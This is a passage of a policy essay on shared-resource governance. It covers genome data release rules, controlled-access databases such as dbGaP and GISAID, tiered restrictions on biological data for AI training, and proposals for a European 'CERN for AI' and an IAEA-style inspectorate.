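*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily schedule to biologists who studied a tiny worm. They had long shared unfinished results to catch errors and coordinate their work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing of the worm's genome, brought the practice to the sequencing of the human genome. Supporters of the schedule also worried that patents on genes would hold back research.

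The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, were able to enforce the rule because they paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. A laboratory that held data back could expect this to count against it when it next applied for a grant, as the economist Heidi Williams (2012) notes in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*. Germany, France and Japan had existing or planned policies that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

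The laboratories and their funders formed a commons, since they made their own rules and could punish members who broke them. Everyone else had open access to the data, and could analyse it and publish before the people who had produced it. In response, the project revised its principles several times between 1998 and 2003 to explain how users should treat the producers fairly.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

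In May 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome within three years. The public project moved its target for finishing from 2005 to 2003 and promised a draft before then. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but for up to two years the sequences of some genes appeared only in its draft.

Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but a contract barred them from passing it on. Companies needed a licence for any product based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would soon publish the same genes. "They didn't want to wait for it," said Craig Venter, who led Celera. Customers of closed AI companies make a similar choice when they pay for a model whose open-weight equivalent is some months away.

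Williams used this overlap to measure how the restrictions affected later work. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been available only from Celera for a time. She counted the scientific papers that linked each gene to a disease or other trait, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. By 2009, Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

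Those figures exaggerate the effect, because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical value. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time, and found that research on them picked up in the first year after they entered the public domain. Her third comparison covered only Celera's genes, of which the public project sequenced 1,047 in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Judging by earlier publications, neither group was more promising. Researchers soon published about as much each year on the later group, but their knowledge of those genes stayed roughly a year behind. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

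Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers think its competition sped up the public project, and getting the whole genome two years early could easily outweigh slower research on 6% of the genes. She suggests that a lump-sum reward might have kept that benefit without slowing the research. For example, a government could have bought out Celera's rights and published the data at once.

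In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents, by contrast, had no important effect on later research or investment on average. They also used the fact that some patent examiners grant more patents than others, so chance partly determines which of two similar genes is patented. Ouellette (2015) highlights this method in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*.

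The two results are compatible. An important reason they differ is probably that a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things, though the studies also cover different genes. A patent makes the gene's sequence public, and many scientists work on patented genes without asking permission, whereas Celera restricted access to the data itself. An average can also hide harmful cases. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two breast-cancer genes to stop other American laboratories from offering tests, until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2013.

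This evidence suggests that the terms for copying a shared model and building on it deserve more attention than its formal ownership. It also gives a rough idea of the harm controlled sharing might do. Celera's terms were looser than those of most approval schemes and applied for two years at most, yet they seem to have left a lasting gap.

### Why NIH began to control access

The reference genome does not describe any one person, but medical research needs DNA from real patients. In 2006 NIH opened dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, for studies that look for genetic variants linked to disease. Only approved researchers could get individual patients' records. NIH published statistics for groups, such as the share of diabetes patients with a certain variant, because these were generally assumed to be anonymous.

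In August 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that the pooled figures from a genetic study can reveal whether a particular person took part. Suppose 30% of gene copies in the general population carry a variant, and a study of 1,000 patients includes a woman who has it on both of her copies. Her presence raises the expected share among the patients by 0.07 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about one point. A single variant therefore reveals almost nothing about whether she took part. But such studies report hundreds of thousands of variants. Someone who already has the woman's DNA profile can check whether the patients' figures lean towards hers more often than chance would explain, and so learn that she was one of the patients and has the disease. Homer's team could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

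Within days, NIH took the totals off its public pages and began requiring approval for access to them. The Wellcome Trust did much the same. In 2018, after reconsidering the risk, NIH reopened public access to the totals for most studies. It could tighten and relax the rules for new users, but it couldn't do anything about copies people had downloaded before August 2008.

Anyone can still read descriptions of the studies in dbGaP. Getting data about individuals takes several steps.

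1. A researcher describes the proposed project, and the researcher's institution co-signs the request. The project has to respect the limits that participants agreed to, such as research on one disease only.
2. Both accept a code of conduct and a contract, the Data Use Certification, NIH explains. The contract forbids them to pass the data to anyone whom NIH has not approved.
3. A committee of NIH staff compares the project with the limits on each dataset.
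4. The researcher downloads the data and has to keep it secure. Since 25 January 2025 this has meant following a detailed federal security standard, according to the University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).
5. The researcher sends NIH progress reports and destroys the data when the project closes. NIH can suspend users who break the terms.

Committees' response times vary greatly. One researcher complained in a public comment to NIH that some committees answered within three working days, while applicants for cancer data were waiting two months. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that some scientists find the decisions arbitrary and that appealing them is difficult or impossible. In Ostrom's terms, dbGaP's researchers are only authorised users, and NIH decides whom to exclude.

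In April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from all its controlled-access databases, citing an executive order on sensitive American data (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The databases cover cancer, Alzheimer's disease and many other subjects. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that NIH would also end those institutions' ongoing projects (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The ban took effect two days after NIH issued the notice and applied to every researcher at those institutions, including those with spotless records.

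A draft policy from December 2025 would require similar controls for many more kinds of human data, including data on proteins and facial images (NIH, 2025). Any database that held such data from NIH-funded research would have to check users' identities, review their requests in advance, restrict sharing with the same countries and meet a security standard. Registration alone would not be enough. The draft gives laboratories six months to make human genomic data available, the same limit that American funders set before the Bermuda Principles.

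### How often approved users break the rules

NIH approved nearly 21,000 requests for data from over 3,300 investigators in 46 countries under its first dbGaP policy, which it replaced in 2014. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* counts 27 reported violations, or about one for every 780 approvals. By July 2018 the number of violations had reached 38. Some were mistakes by people submitting data, not by users.

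NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes one case in which a dataset included a participant who had withdrawn from the study. By the time the institution noticed, 49 approved users had downloaded the file. NIH asked all of them to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them, and confirmed that they had. This is about as close as anyone has come to recalling a file. NIH could do it because it had a list of everyone who held a copy, and because all 49 cooperated.

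The low number of known violations offers only limited reassurance, because some, such as a user privately giving the data to a friend, might never be detected. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in 2025 that NIH had learned of violations from progress reports, whistleblowers and researchers who disclosed their own, but had no procedure for comprehensively checking whether users followed the rules. The cases confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024 included compromised servers, research outside the approved project and access by people without approval.

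Keeping the data on the steward's own computers should help, but only if the software enforces the rules. All of Us, a large NIH research programme, lets approved scientists analyse volunteers' health and genetic records on a cloud platform but forbids them to download individual records. Digital Health Insights reports that government inspectors started such a download by ticking a box saying they understood the policy. The operator said its system could not distinguish individual records from harmless results, so it relied on warnings and later monitoring.

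### GISAID and the price of sharing viruses

A leak of patients' data mainly harms the patients and their relatives, whereas data about dangerous viruses could in principle help someone start a pandemic. Yet the best-known restrictions on virus data came from a dispute over credit and vaccines, not from concern about weapons.

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Scientists had similar complaints about public databases, where others could use their sequences without crediting them. GISAID, a database that opened in 2008, required users to give their names, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them and not share the data with anyone outside GISAID. Laboratories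 that distrusted fully open databases were willing to contribute on those terms. During the covid pandemic GISAID became the world's main collection of the virus's sequences, with over 15 million by 2023.

GISAID's users and contributors had little control over it. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed a letter asking colleagues to use fully open databases as well, because GISAID barred users from passing on its data, which made the data hard to combine or republish. In March 2023 an international group found sequences on GISAID from samples that Chinese scientists had collected at the Wuhan market where many of the first known Covid-19 patients had worked or shopped. The group published an analysis, and GISAID accused it of breaking the access agreement and temporarily cut off its members. They denied breaking the agreement and said they had offered to collaborate. The next month, the journal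 *Science* reported that researchers had lost access after disagreements with GISAID and that even its funders were unsure who oversaw its founder, Peter Bogner. GISAID rejected the criticism.

GISAID's agreement stopped scientists from copying the collection into a rival database, so they could hardly switch to another one. At most, they could start again and ask every laboratory to resubmit its data, whereas Redis users who disliked a decision could fork the software. A steward of model weights that forbids copying would have the same power over its users, so it would need elections, an outside appeal body or some other check that GISAID lacked.

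### The pandemic agreement

Governments are now negotiating their own rules. The World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left the details of access and benefit sharing to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they settle the annex.

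Negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes a central dispute over when users should have to accept binding terms. More than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would bind users as soon as they got access. The European Union and other rich countries warned that strict terms at the earliest stage would slow research and encourage companies to avoid the system.

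In July the African countries proposed a network in which each country keeps control of its own samples and raw data. The EU preferred to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both plans would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and the sequences made from it, so that people could trace their origin. Almost every regional bloc called for contracts at the opening of the September session (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Delegates were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases the rules should cover (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another session in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) said that member states still intended to finish the annex by May 2027.

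James Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that the whole bargain depends on weak leverage, because a manufacturer can often get a virus from another country or its sequence from another database, and it may be impossible to prove which copy it used. Restrictions on access also hinder scientists who need to work together quickly. Love, who runs a campaign group on access to knowledge and medicines, would instead impose the obligations when a manufacturer asks a government to authorise or buy its product.

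That would be easier to enforce, because a company cannot hide a vaccine it wants to sell. But it gives most of the power to countries with large markets. A small African country cannot demand much from a manufacturer that could do without its business, so it would depend on Europe or the United States to make demands on its behalf. The same applies to AI. Governments of large markets could require companies that sell hosted access there to contribute to a shared model, whereas a ban on using shared data or weights without contributing would be hard to police.

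### Grading biological data by risk

Some biologists now want to restrict a small amount of virus data because of what AI models could learn from it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, makes the case for this, and a longer paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out five levels.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
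|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Users whose identity the provider has verified |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular project, on secure computers |
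| 4 | How altered viruses become worse than known natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance, under the closest monitoring |

The evidence so far suggests that withholding data can limit what a model is able to do. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left many virus sequences out of the training data, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. When some of the proposal's supporters fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it recovered part of that ability. If outsiders could not get such data, developers could publish models like Evo 2 with less worry that someone would retrain them. However, Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models can predict how well a virus will grow using only its sequence. If that works generally, restricting the more detailed laboratory data at levels 3 and 4 would achieve much less.

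At the upper levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing centre and take away only checked results. They could train models there but could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses the plan alongside a separate proposal for tiered access to biological AI tools themselves.

Bloomfield and colleagues have clearly learned from NIH's difficulties. They want an independent board to write the rules, since an agency that funds research is poorly placed to police it. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The rules would also cover private companies but would restrict only new data, and the authorities would lift the restrictions for any virus causing a serious outbreak. That exception is sensible but would have to take effect within days, when officials might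 know least about the virus. The plan also needs other countries to adopt similar rules, or the data will appear elsewhere.

### From genomes to model weights

NIH already applies controlled access to some model weights. A generative model can memorise parts of its training data, which someone might later extract. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) therefore treats the parameters of any such model trained on controlled data as if they were data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who have NIH's approval, and must delete it when the project ends. NIH calls this an interim rule, and its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025) sought ideas on limiting leaks from shared models.

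Much of the controlled-access routine for genomic data would suit a shared frontier model. A steward could verify applicants, require their institutions to co-sign, keep a list of every copy and suspend people who broke the terms. If a few governments paid for most of the computing, they could enforce sharing among developers, as NIH and Wellcome did among genome labs after the Bermuda Principles.

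Reviewing each project's purpose would work less well for general AI models. A committee can tell whether a diabetes study fits a dataset that patients gave for diabetes research, but a general model can be used for almost anything. Someone approved to study proteins could use the same copy to write malware without the steward seeing it. NIH's sanctions work best on scientists who publish what they do and will need its data and money again, so they would not deter a spy with a false identity.

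The biggest difference is how much damage one dishonest or careless user can do. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted the weights online, and hobbyists were soon running them on laptops. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help identify the source of a leak but cannot undo it.

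Under its first policy, dbGaP had 3,300 investigators. If a steward gave a frontier model's weights to that many people, and each copy had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 96%. Controlled sharing of downloadable copies can therefore work for a handful of well-guarded institutions, but hardly for a whole research community.

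A secure computing centre like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose would let many more people study a model closely by inspecting and fine-tuning its weights, which ordinary hosted access does not allow. A frontier model's size would help prevent anyone from copying it out of the centre. If the centre let out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying a 2.8-terabyte model would take 280 days, and several newer models would probably have overtaken it by then.

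## A research consortium modelled on CERN

A secure computing centre needs a model to host, and companies have trained nearly all the models near the frontier. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to pay jointly for a laboratory that would train its own models. CERN is a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where European countries have built machines together that few of them could have afforded alone.

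### How CERN is run

European physicists and diplomats planned a joint laboratory after the Second World War, partly to stop scientists from leaving for the United States. In 1953, twelve countries signed the convention that established the laboratory, CERN. The convention limits CERN to fundamental research and closely related work. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

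The CERN Council sets the programme and budget and appoints the director-general. Each member state has one vote, although contributions depend on national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the total, and some small countries pay less than 1%. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, instead tied votes to each member's investment.

CERN had 25 member states after Slovenia joined in 2025, and together they pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. CERN employs about 2,700 people, who mostly build and run the machines. More than 12,000 visiting scientists do most of the research, and universities and institutes in over 70 countries pay their salaries.

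The visitors also make many of their own rules. The two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main machine, each involve thousands of physicists from roughly 200 institutes. The institutes' representatives elect the experiment's leader, and the institutes share running costs according to how many qualified scientists each has, much as Törbel's villagers owed work in proportion to their cows. CERN is therefore closer to a commons than a national supercomputer is, although the governments decide which machines to build. The LHC experiments start to release their data to outsiders about five years after collecting it.

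### Why governments could share physics

CERN's members had little reason to hide its results from each other. Britain and France were developing nuclear weapons when CERN began, but they did that work in national laboratories. No company could sell the Higgs boson, a particle CERN's scientists discovered in 2012. CERN even put the software for its most valuable by-product, the World Wide Web, in the public domain in 1993.

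CERN did not have to outspend an industry, because no company wanted to build a large collider. Its main competitors were other public laboratories, which had less secure budgets. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a collider that would have been more powerful than CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN's Council approved the LHC a year later and kept funding it until it opened in 2008. The LHC was still the world's most powerful collider in 2026.

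Frontier models are very different from what CERN shares. Companies earn billions from them, armed forces want them, and newer models usually overtake them within months. The founders of an AI consortium could not simply copy CERN's convention. A duty to publish everything would prevent the consortium from withholding a dangerous model. A ban on military work would be hard to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because both defenders and attackers could use it.

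### The main European blueprint

The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017, and others have since used the name for several different institutions. *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) discusses earlier European proposals, including a "CERN for AI in Science" from the European Commission's scientific advisers and an "AI moonshot" from a confederation of research laboratories. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the idea in 2024.

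The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, published in January 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory to develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and to speed up uses of AI that benefit society. At least a quarter of the laboratory's staff spending and computing power would go to basic research, such as working out how models reach their answers. The rest could go to training large models, applying them to problems such as cybersecurity and managing power grids, and designing hardware.

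The laboratory would organise this research quite differently from CERN, borrowing from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. After three months in which they had to defend their plans to experts, programme directors would get money and considerable freedom to pursue an ambitious goal for five to seven years. The Centre thinks the laboratory could be worthwhile even if only about 10% of its programmes met their goals.

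Most programmes would involve universities and companies across Europe. Programmes with dangerous or militarily useful results would go into a higher security tier, where a permanent team would work at a guarded central site with very few outside partners. This arrangement would also let many countries host some of the work, which should make it easier to persuade them to pay.

#### Members and votes

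The founding members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to models in the higher tier. Partial members would pay much less, but would have access only to less sensitive research and models that ran on the laboratory's computers. The board could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access or expel it for a serious breach, such as passing on technology without permission. Strategic decisions might need a supermajority both of all full members and of the founders, so that later members could not change the laboratory's mission against the founders' wishes.

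National political representatives would sit on the board, because the Centre expects governments to try to influence the laboratory anyway and prefers that they do so openly. The representatives would set strategy but leave daily decisions to the management. Two independent groups of experts would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and one on training and releasing large models. Companies could give advice but would have no vote.

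Under these rules, governments would have more control than the people who use the models. A hospital in Lisbon could influence the laboratory only through Portugal's representative, who would also have to consider Portuguese industry, universities and foreign policy. CERN's physicists have their own elected bodies within the experiments, but the blueprint's programme directors would be appointed. The laboratory would be a commons for states, and hospitals, schools and other users would need some form of representation for it to be much of a commons for them too.

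The Centre recommends setting up the consortium as a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that EU law allows for research. It can take money from governments and companies, admit countries outside the EU and pay competitive salaries. A treaty organisation like CERN would take too long to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, is a Joint Undertaking and started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC recruited only 21 more people in 2023, bringing its staff to 36, partly because it had few administrators and needed rare specialists.

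#### Money and chips

The Centre estimated that the laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and private partners would pay most of it. Later, the laboratory could also earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computers.

The Centre considered existing European programmes too small because an EU "AI factory" could spend at most €400 million on computing. That would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of over 100,000. At the same price per chip, €25 billion would buy roughly 310,000. The Centre puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so replacing all 310,000 on that schedule would cost over €6 billion a year, nearly five times what CERN's members contribute annually.

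#### Who would receive the weights

The blueprint has a separate answer for each level of danger.

| Risk from releasing the model | What the laboratory would do with the weights | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Publish them | Anyone |
| Too high for publication | License them to qualified companies, which would help to fund its research | Those companies and their customers |
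| Extreme | Keep them and run the model itself | Customers of its own hosted service |

A hosted service could earn more than the research cost, and the Centre suggests members might share the surplus. That would give governments a financial interest in classifying a model as too dangerous to publish. The independent experts could object, but the board would have the final say.

The table also implies that the laboratory would become less open as it became more successful. If its best model matched the frontier in finding software flaws, the laboratory would probably offer hosted access with filters and vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Users would notice little difference from a company's service in daily use. But a single foreign government could not order the laboratory to cut them off, and member governments would have to answer to their own voters for any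 decision to do so.

### RAISE and EFAI

By December 2026 the EU had started two smaller projects, one to help scientists use AI and one to do frontier research.

The first is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that coordinates money, computers, data and people at existing institutions instead of gathering them at one site. The European Commission launched its pilot phase in Copenhagen in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research budget (Gülen, 2025, *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*). The wider package included €600 million for access to large computing centres and €75 million for training researchers. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a related call for institutes to form a distributed "European AI Institute" with a common research programme and jointly supervised doctoral students.

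RAISE may become much larger. *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article on the Breton news site Breizh-Info, gives a figure of over €3 billion a year by 2028. Even then, RAISE's main purpose would be to help biologists, chemists and other scientists use AI, which does not require owning a frontier model.

The second project is closer to the blueprint. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris together with the Commission. They want it to be a non-profit laboratory for research that would take too long for investors and need more computing than universities have, according to the Élysée's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research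 lab*.

EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal entity that at least three EU countries can set up with the Commission's approval. Its first phase has a budget of more than €1 billion. Private founding partners, including the chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the company that owns Lidl supermarkets, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to contribute 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers for five years.

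According to the announcement, EFAI will work on the basis of "open science". Laboratories that use this phrase may publish papers, code or data without publishing model weights, so it does not settle who will get EFAI's models. It also does not settle what EFAI will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, whereas the Centre's blueprint has a procedure for this.

The founders also want EFAI to produce new companies. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the plan included spin-outs, along with research on AI agents, robots and models that simulate the physical world. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed an earlier version of the plan, under which EFAI would hand over promising projects once private investors could take them on. That might be good for European industry, but a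 model handed over this way would stop being shared at about the time it became useful. To prevent this, the members could keep a permanent right to use the weights of any model they had paid for, including for public services.

EFAI's supporters have also faced doubts in Brussels. A month before the launch, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the Commission was concentrating on industrial uses of AI instead of developing highly capable models of its own. EFAI might be an exception to that policy or the start of a new one.

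### What a billion euros buys

Meta alone planned to invest about $125 billion in 2026, so EFAI's first billion euros would cover three or four days of that spending. The Centre's larger blueprint would cost roughly a tenth of what Meta was investing per year. These comparisons somewhat overstate the gap, because Meta's money also pays for data centres that run Facebook and Instagram, and EFAI is getting computers on top of its cash.

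The computing is more impressive than the cash. A hundred million chip-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, together they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. That is about 30 times what Alibaba used to train Qwen3-235B. It is also about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, but less than a third of its estimate for Grok 4.

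EFAI could not use all that time to train one model, because researchers also need computers to test new ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, with much less going to the final training of the models it released. Public supercomputers also divide their time among many projects, and training a large model needs thousands of well-connected chips at once. Still, EFAI could probably train a strong model if the countries gave it a large enough block of time on one machine.

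EFAI could not also serve that model to much of Europe. If 50 million people each used one minute of chip time a day, they would need about 300 million chip-hours a year, three times EFAI's whole allowance. The one-minute figure is invented, and many simple requests take far less, but an agent working on a long task could take far more. To reach many people with its models, EFAI would have to publish the weights or license them to hosting companies.

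### Would it speed up the race?

Some critics object that another frontier laboratory would put more pressure on existing ones to release models before testing them properly. The Centre expects the opposite. It thinks a non-profit would be less exposed to the pressure to "release or perish" and could set an example by adopting strict safety rules. It also wants the laboratory to do reliability research that others could use.

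But a non-profit owned by governments would face political pressure. European leaders justify these projects mainly by competitiveness and sovereignty, and a minister who had spent billions would want results before the next election. The laboratory would also be a competitor, even if a careful one, because the blueprint would allow it to spend up to three-quarters of its resources on work other than basic research, and the Centre wants it eventually to be able to advance the world's most capable systems.

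EFAI is too small for its entry to change much about what OpenAI or Anthropic does. But it is also too small to provide a substitute for people who lose access to a company's model. If its budget grew enough for it to provide one, it could also affect the race. The objection would then be more serious, and the members would need a rule about when to stop training or delay a release.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more radical proposal, which would end the race by giving a single body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI. Similar work elsewhere would be banned. The plan would need the agreement of the United States and China, and probably inspections to enforce the ban. The consortium would also have far more power than any AI company has, so who could vote in it would matter a great deal.

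### Too slow for AI

CERN built its accelerators slowly. Its convention came into force in 1954, its first large accelerator started up in 1959, and the LHC opened 14 years after the Council approved it. Physicists could wait because the laws of nature would not change in the meantime.

AI developers can't wait that long, and Europe's new laboratory is already late. The Centre expected the project, then called the European Frontier AI Initiative, to launch in the first quarter of 2026. Bertuzzi reported that its funding, location and leadership were undecided in February. The governments launched it in December, and it should start work more than a year after the launch date the Centre expected.

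The Centre for Future Generations wrote that the cost of developing a frontier model was rising 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a budget that covers one frontier model now would cover less than a third of one a year later. The Centre saw this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to doubt that the members would keep up, because they would have to agree to much larger contributions almost every year. By contrast, CERN's members have kept their payments fairly steady for decades.

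Supporters can reply that matching a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, as Chinese developers have shown by getting within months of the frontier on smaller budgets. EFAI's founders also hope to find methods that go beyond today's large language models, rather than follow the leaders exactly. One good new method could be worth more than a large computing cluster. It is reasonable for a research laboratory to bet on finding one, but a hospital or a water company cannot plan around that possibility. A consortium that bought a licence to existing weights or maintained a strong open-weight model might be useful to them much sooner.

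The members could at least avoid slowing themselves down. The Centre advises against making decisions by consensus, because one government could then hold up the others. It would also help to have a budget for five or more years and a director who could hire people and buy chips without asking the board each time. EFAI's private commitments run for five years, which is better than an annual grant but not much longer than the life of its chips.

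### Theft from a shared laboratory

A laboratory with many member countries is harder to protect than one company. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale for describing how well a developer protects its weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
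|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individual hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most operations by the world's leading intelligence services |
| 5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

RAND assumed that attackers at the fifth level might have 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to prepare. It concluded that nobody could yet run a frontier laboratory securely enough to withstand such attackers, and that a developer would need help from a national-security agency to do so. Many of its recommendations would also limit collaboration, such as keeping as few copies of the weights as possible, storing them on tightly controlled machines and giving very few people access to them.

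A consortium tends to add people and machines that a thief could use to steal a model, because its members want their own scientists on the staff, a computing centre in their own country and information about what they are paying for. Visitors make CERN stronger, but at an AI laboratory they would also be a security risk. The press release about EFAI invites attention from foreign spies, although EFAI's early models may not be worth stealing.

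An international consortium can lose its secrets through a less important partner, as happened with uranium enrichment. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop gas centrifuges together through a company called Urenco. The machines make fuel for power stations, but they can also make material for bombs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, helped to translate secret documents about the centrifuges. He took designs to Pakistan in 1975, used them in its nuclear weapons programme and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

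Urenco survived the theft and later supplied centrifuges for plants in the United States and France as a "black box", so the operators could produce enriched uranium without learning how the machines were built. An AI consortium could similarly give members as much use of its model as they had paid for while keeping the weights at one or two secure sites, where researchers could examine them. The Centre's blueprint has a similar arrangement for its most sensitive work, but it would also license some dangerous models to qualified companies, and each licence would add another place where the models could be stolen.

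Keeping the weights at one site gives the host country a lot of power over the other members. CERN's agreement with its host, Switzerland, bars Swiss officials from entering its premises without the director-general's consent. An AI laboratory would want the same protection so that its host could not suddenly close it, as the United States in effect did with Fable 5. An EDIC is subject to EU law and the law of its home country, so EFAI's members would have to negotiate any stronger guarantees. A second copy of the weights in another member country would be a sensible safeguard, and worth the small extra risk of theft.

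Even with good guarantees, the members might distrust each other. One government could pass the model to its armed forces, or use its seat on the board to learn about a software flaw before the others had repaired it. These temptations would grow as the model became more capable. Security that keeps out foreign intelligence services would also have to apply to the members' own services, which are the most likely to be helping defend the laboratory.

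### Inspectors instead of builders

A last group of critics thinks governments should inspect other people's AI before they build their own. They usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and research reactors into bombs. Unlike CERN, the agency does not run a large research laboratory. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI projects might eventually need a similar agency, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea.

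The argument for inspection is strong if the main worry is a catastrophe. A European laboratory would not stop a careless company in California or Shenzhen, but inspectors could test that company's models and check its security. They would also cost much less than a frontier training programme. However, European countries can build EFAI without anyone else's permission, whereas inspectors could only go where governments let them in. The agency would be of limited use without the United States and China.

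AI would also be harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and compare it with a country's records, yet Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. Governments could count advanced chips and look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity. However, the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and copies of a model are files, which inspectors can't weigh. Inspectors would therefore need to see how developers used their chips and test the finished models. Companies would resist this because it would expose their secrets.

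So far, governments have agreed mostly on principles. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. That is a good reason to cooperate, but governments could do so either by exchanging warnings about serious incidents or by creating an inspectorate.

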